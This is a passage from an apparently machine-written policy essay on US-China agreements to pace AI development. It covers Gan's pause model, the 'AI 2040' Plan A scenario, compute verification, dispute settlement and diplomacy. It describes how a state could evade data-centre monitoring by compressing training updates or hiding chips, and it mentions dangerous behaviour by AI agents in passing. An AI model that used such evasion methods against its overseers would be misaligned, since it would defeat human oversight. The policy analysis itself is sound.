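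In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research lowers the global risk from 80% to 29%, so using the lead for this research can be well worthwhile. The argument supports a unilateral slowdown of several months, or perhaps a year if the follower depends as heavily on copying as Gan assumes, but not one of several years. Even a short slowdown requires good intelligence about Chinese progress and a government willing to restart quickly.

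### China's response

Chinese officials have called for safer AI without offering to slow down. Xi said during his visit to Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

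Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's plan because it combined a global slowdown with restrictions on China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing had some reason to read the proposal as an attempt to keep China behind, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

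The US and Chinese governments are at least talking. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China later called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has announced that the talks will cover a speed limit.

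Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks how Beijing would view cooperation on safety if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Chip controls can let the United States slow down alone for longer, but they also give China a reason to distrust any proposal for a joint slowdown.

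## What an agreement between rival states would need

A country that slows down alone must speed up again when its rival catches up. If both countries stop, neither loses ground, so the pause can last longer. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of a catastrophe somewhere. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers that to 27%, only slightly below the 29% the leader could reach by pausing alone. A joint pause is safer mainly because it can last longer. Two years lowers the risk to 7%, and three years lowers it to 2.3%.

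If one country's AI remains dangerous after the other completes the takeoff, the risk after a two-year pause is 79% instead of 7%. All these figures assume that both countries keep their word, so each needs a way to check that the other does.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A. The group released it on 9 July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement and arrives in 2040 with one. The plan has four stages:

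1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Each declares its compute, and companies everywhere stop training new models while the two governments set up inspections.
2. In the early 2030s companies resume training, but only in audited data centres. Both governments raise a ceiling on capability at the same rate and at the same time.
3. In 2035 development stops at about the level of top human experts. Researchers use these models to work on alignment.
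4. In 2040 development restarts, once the governments are confident that the AIs are aligned.

Under the plan, companies must also publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models, a rule called total research transparency. Rivals can then copy a discovery at once, so the company that made it gains little, and foreign experts can object to dangerous research early. Companies still keep their model weights secret, because a hidden project could use them.

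*AI 2040* assumes that the United States makes wise decisions while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, says China signs because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to defeat. But the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may not believe an eight-month gap in AI threatens it, since it leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of the scenario's creators replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time.

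The AI Futures Project does not propose a permanent stop because it expects any treaty to collapse eventually. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that it would be better for a race to resume soon under good conditions than later in chaos. A stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would hold development back until superintelligence could be built safely, potentially for decades. The AI Futures Project says a long stop is preferable if the treaty is stable and more capable AIs would add more danger than help with safety.

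### Declaring and counting chips

Verification would begin with each government declaring its AI chips, their locations and their uses. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declaration is accurate, that the declared chips are used only as the agreement allows, and that no large stock of chips has been left out.

New chips are the easiest to track. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. Auditors in the factories could check that every new chip goes to a licensed data centre. For older chips, auditors could compare sales records with what they find in data centres. The largest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily.

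Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if chips reported their own location, but each country would have to trust the hardware. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both trusted, even after decades of arms-control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it.

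### Telling training from inference

During the first stage of Plan A, data centres may run existing models but not train new ones. The same chips can do both, so counting chips is not enough to verify compliance.

One method relies on the amount of data that training has to move. During training, racks of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers, while a rack that serves customers mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining connection.

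Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and an update uses one byte for each, so the update is one terabyte. A connection of one terabyte per second would carry it in a second, while one of ten megabytes per second, which may be enough for text, would take about 28 hours.

A cheating country could compress the updates. One existing technique makes them 146 times smaller than the usual four-byte version and sends them only once every 30 training steps. Each update would then take about 46 minutes to send under the same limit. If 30 steps take five minutes of computing, training would run about ten times slower than normal, which would hinder cheating but not prevent it. The technique has so far been used to train only a much smaller model, on about 20 groups of chips, while a frontier data centre would need thousands of groups.

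Inspectors could add a second check by recording what enters and leaves each rack. A separate computer would repeat a random sample of the work with an approved model and compare the answers. If it repeats one computation in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *n* forbidden computations is *1 − 0.999^n*. That is 63% for 1,000 computations and 95% for 3,000. Training a model takes far more, so even a small sample can expose it, provided the approved program cannot be used to conceal training.

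However, the checking computer could leak customers' messages or a company's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore suggests running such checks in a data centre that both sides have verified and that can keep private data from being revealed. According to the paper, countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

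| Tool | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Usable now, given access |
| Factory and sales records | Where chips went | Records exist; rivals would need access |
| Location checks built into chips | Where a chip is without a visit | Needs hardware both sides trust |
| Network recorders and repeated samples | A data centre runs only approved models | Still in development |
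| Memory wipes | No rack stores the results of secret training | First test took about 24 hours and left over 100 terabytes unwiped |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result without revealing the data | The right model produced an answer | In one small experiment, a million times slower than the original work |

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring hardware would take one to two years to develop. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a version that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. But the field is small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people as part of the field's beginnings, and the engineering firm Amodo calls for many more teams in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

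Without this hardware, states would have to give up much more to make an agreement work. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments had not prepared, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. Embedded evaluators may be enough to check a domestic company, but a foreign state can tamper with the hardware or its supply chain, so rivals need stronger proof.

### What undeclared chips could do

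The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country might hide the other 1.5% and use them to build a dangerous AI, but the group calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

Gan's equations give a similar answer. Suppose a country has a chip stock as large as the leader's, hides 1.5% of it, and uses all the hidden chips for research. The hidden project then has 3% of the compute the leader would normally spend on research. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the project starts at 17% of the leader's speed. If its stock never grows and it learns nothing from outside, it needs about 15 years to complete the takeoff. With 5% of the chips hidden, it would need about eight years, and with 10%, about six.

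These times would shrink if the project obtained better methods or a stolen model. In *AI 2040*'s default forecast, the step from an AI that dominates top human experts to superintelligence takes only two months. The plan therefore keeps weights secret even though it makes research public.

Open research has a similar weakness. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* argued that someone would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and that governments should restrict such knowledge instead. Another replied that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it in secret. Openness makes it harder for governments to hide what they know, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips. The rule is safest if inspectors find nearly all the chips and publication does discourage companies from looking for better algorithms.

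### The response window

Detecting a secret project helps only if there is still time to respond. The response window is the time between the start of a rival's secret advance and the moment when a response would come too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan measures this window by how long the follower would need to overtake the paused leader.

The window is 12 months when a joint pause begins. It falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country's AI has improved. The window shrinks because both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret project that starts later can do its research faster.

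To find out when an agreement stops working, Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes. A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. The countries then choose how much monitoring to pay for. With *m* as the rate at which monitoring discovers a secret advance, in discoveries per month, and *w* as the response window in months, the argument has four steps:

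1. A secret advance escapes notice throughout the window with probability *e^(−mw)*.
2. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes notice and 1.0 if its rival finds out and restarts. Cheating does not pay if its average result is at most 2.5, which requires *m × w* to be at least 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country *27 × m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
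4. The agreement can therefore hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The window passes the critical length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

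In this model, a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68% of the time. Countries comply because the 32% chance of ending up in a race is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, this would cost about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth.

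### Making an agreement last

Several changes would move the date on which Gan's agreement fails. He assumes a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
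| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer, which in Gan's example raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could overtake it.

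Plan A's pause lasts five years. If Gan's equations are extended over that period, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until about month 37, and adding matched safety research extends it to about month 42. The agreement would last almost the full five years only if monitoring cost about a sixth of his starting figure. Near the end, the response window would be little more than a month, so a government that needed two months to restart would be too late.

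Plan A may do better than this, because Gan assumes that a cheating country can use its usual share of a growing stock of chips. Under Plan A, auditors would watch nearly all chips, leaving a secret project only the few they missed. If that hidden stock could not grow, the window would not shrink for the reason Gan gives. His calculation would then apply mainly to a government that expelled the inspectors and took over its data centres. Everyone would notice this at once, but rivals would still have very little time to respond.

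An agreement is harder to reach between evenly matched countries. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and started six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No agreement could begin at Gan's starting cost, but one could at half that cost. If the two countries' AIs were equally capable, an agreement could hold until month 12.4 if a country that cheated needed a 12-month lead to win a lasting advantage. If it needed only a six-month lead, the agreement could not begin.

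The dates also depend heavily on the invented values. If Gan replaces the mild risks in his example with those of his main scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The dates therefore don't forecast how long a treaty would last. The more reliable lesson is that inspections have to get faster or cheaper if chips keep accumulating during a pause.

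### Stored-up compute after a collapse

Plan A holds back better algorithms but lets countries build huge numbers of chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wood. If the agreement collapsed, developers could immediately use all those chips for research, and progress might be far faster than if nobody had paused.

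In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it grows about a thousandfold in five years, and research becomes 32 times as fast. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months before the pause would then take about one month. Destroying the chips would help only if very few survived:

| Chips destroyed when the agreement collapses | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 month |
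| 90% | about 3 months |
| 99% | about 8 months |
| 99.9% | about 18 months |

*AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival's forces. If the agreement ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips rather than lose them. The United States likewise destroys its chips in Mongolia. But if even a tenth of the chips survived, for instance because the owner hesitated, the takeoff could still be six times as fast as it would have been without a pause.

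Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building up compute makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable and the destruction would really happen. More chips would let more AIs work on alignment before a hidden project could succeed. A participant in the LessWrong discussion preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. That would leave much less compute to misuse after a collapse, but better algorithms would make every hidden chip more dangerous.

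Safety knowledge gained during the pause would make a fast restart less dangerous. A collapse of the agreement would be worst if chips had accumulated but safety research had produced little.

### Settling disputes

Inspectors can establish what a country is doing, but the two governments must still decide whether to allow it. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make an AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they argue and threaten each other before agreeing to a ban.

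*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for such disputes. Each country would put a large part of its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how they would resolve a disagreement. A country that depended less on AI could trigger the destruction of compute to weaken the other. The author who replied said the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even an informal arrangement would improve on today's race.

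His reply is reasonable as a comparison with having no agreement, but the missing procedure gives governments a reason not to sign. They could at least settle in advance who investigates an alleged breach, how long the investigation may take and which responses short of destruction are allowed.

The same critique warns that if most businesses and citizens rely on AI, equipment that records the work of data centres could also expose users' private conversations. Plan A reserves only a small fraction of compute for services that keep no records. The author replied that the plan could work with a much larger private share, and that secretive races between companies and states would threaten privacy more.

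### Arms control and the ozone layer

Rivals have verified agreements before. Countries that give up nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the facilities, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. For two decades American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few factories can make them and inspectors can count them.

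The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails in several ways. A missile has one purpose, but the same chip can be used to serve customers or train a new model. A fixed stock of chips also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but there is no similar alarm for a dangerous advance in AI, and experts may disagree about whether such an advance has happened. The threat to destroy compute is therefore less credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation, and a false alarm is harder to rule out.

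Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring requires but not this loss of security, so it may make cooperation look easier than it would be.

Under the Montreal Protocol, nearly every country agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, so joining was often in a country's own interest. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to each other. But cheating could be much more dangerous under an AI agreement, because a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain lasting power over all the others, while one that secretly made banned refrigerant gained a little money and did a little damage. Industry also found substitutes for the banned chemicals, and there is no obvious substitute for the most capable AI.

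Arms treaties also suggest how long an agreement might last. The START treaties and their successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Plan A needs about 11 years, from 2029 to 2040, which falls well between these two durations but is longer than most governments stay in office.

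### Countries outside the agreement

Plan A begins with two countries because they have most of the ability to build frontier AI. Other countries later accept the same rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they get little real say. Astral Codex Ten calls their participation a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary".

That may be true at first, but as training gets cheaper, more countries could build a dangerous model, and a company that disliked the rules could move to one of them. Some third countries matter from the start. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, and Canada and Mongolia would each have to host data centres belonging to the rival of a powerful neighbour. These countries would have good reason to demand a vote, but China might refuse any system in which American allies could outvote it.

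Amodei would begin instead with coordination among democracies. A group that included the main chip-making countries could control much of the chip supply, and could train inspectors and test the equipment before it had to rely on them. But the group would leave out China, so its members could slow down only until China caught up. Such a group is therefore useful for preparation and for a short slowdown, but not for a pause of several years.

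### Diplomacy so far

Alongside the talks between the United States and China, Britain is seeking a global agreement. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China.

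On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). His office also wants it to promote beneficial uses of AI. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, although Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

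These principles could make a later pacing agreement easier, though none of them limits how fast anyone may develop AI or requires a country to declare its chips. Governments that report incidents to one another would learn sooner about dangerous behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, and independent checks would give inspectors experience.

Even this modest agreement faces strong resistance. President Trump rejects global AI rules, as Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise to this moment'*. Burnham nevertheless used the same United Nations speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles, and describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or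 Beijing could block a common text. Britain could then go ahead with whichever countries agreed, but the compact would not bind the two countries that any long slowdown depends on.
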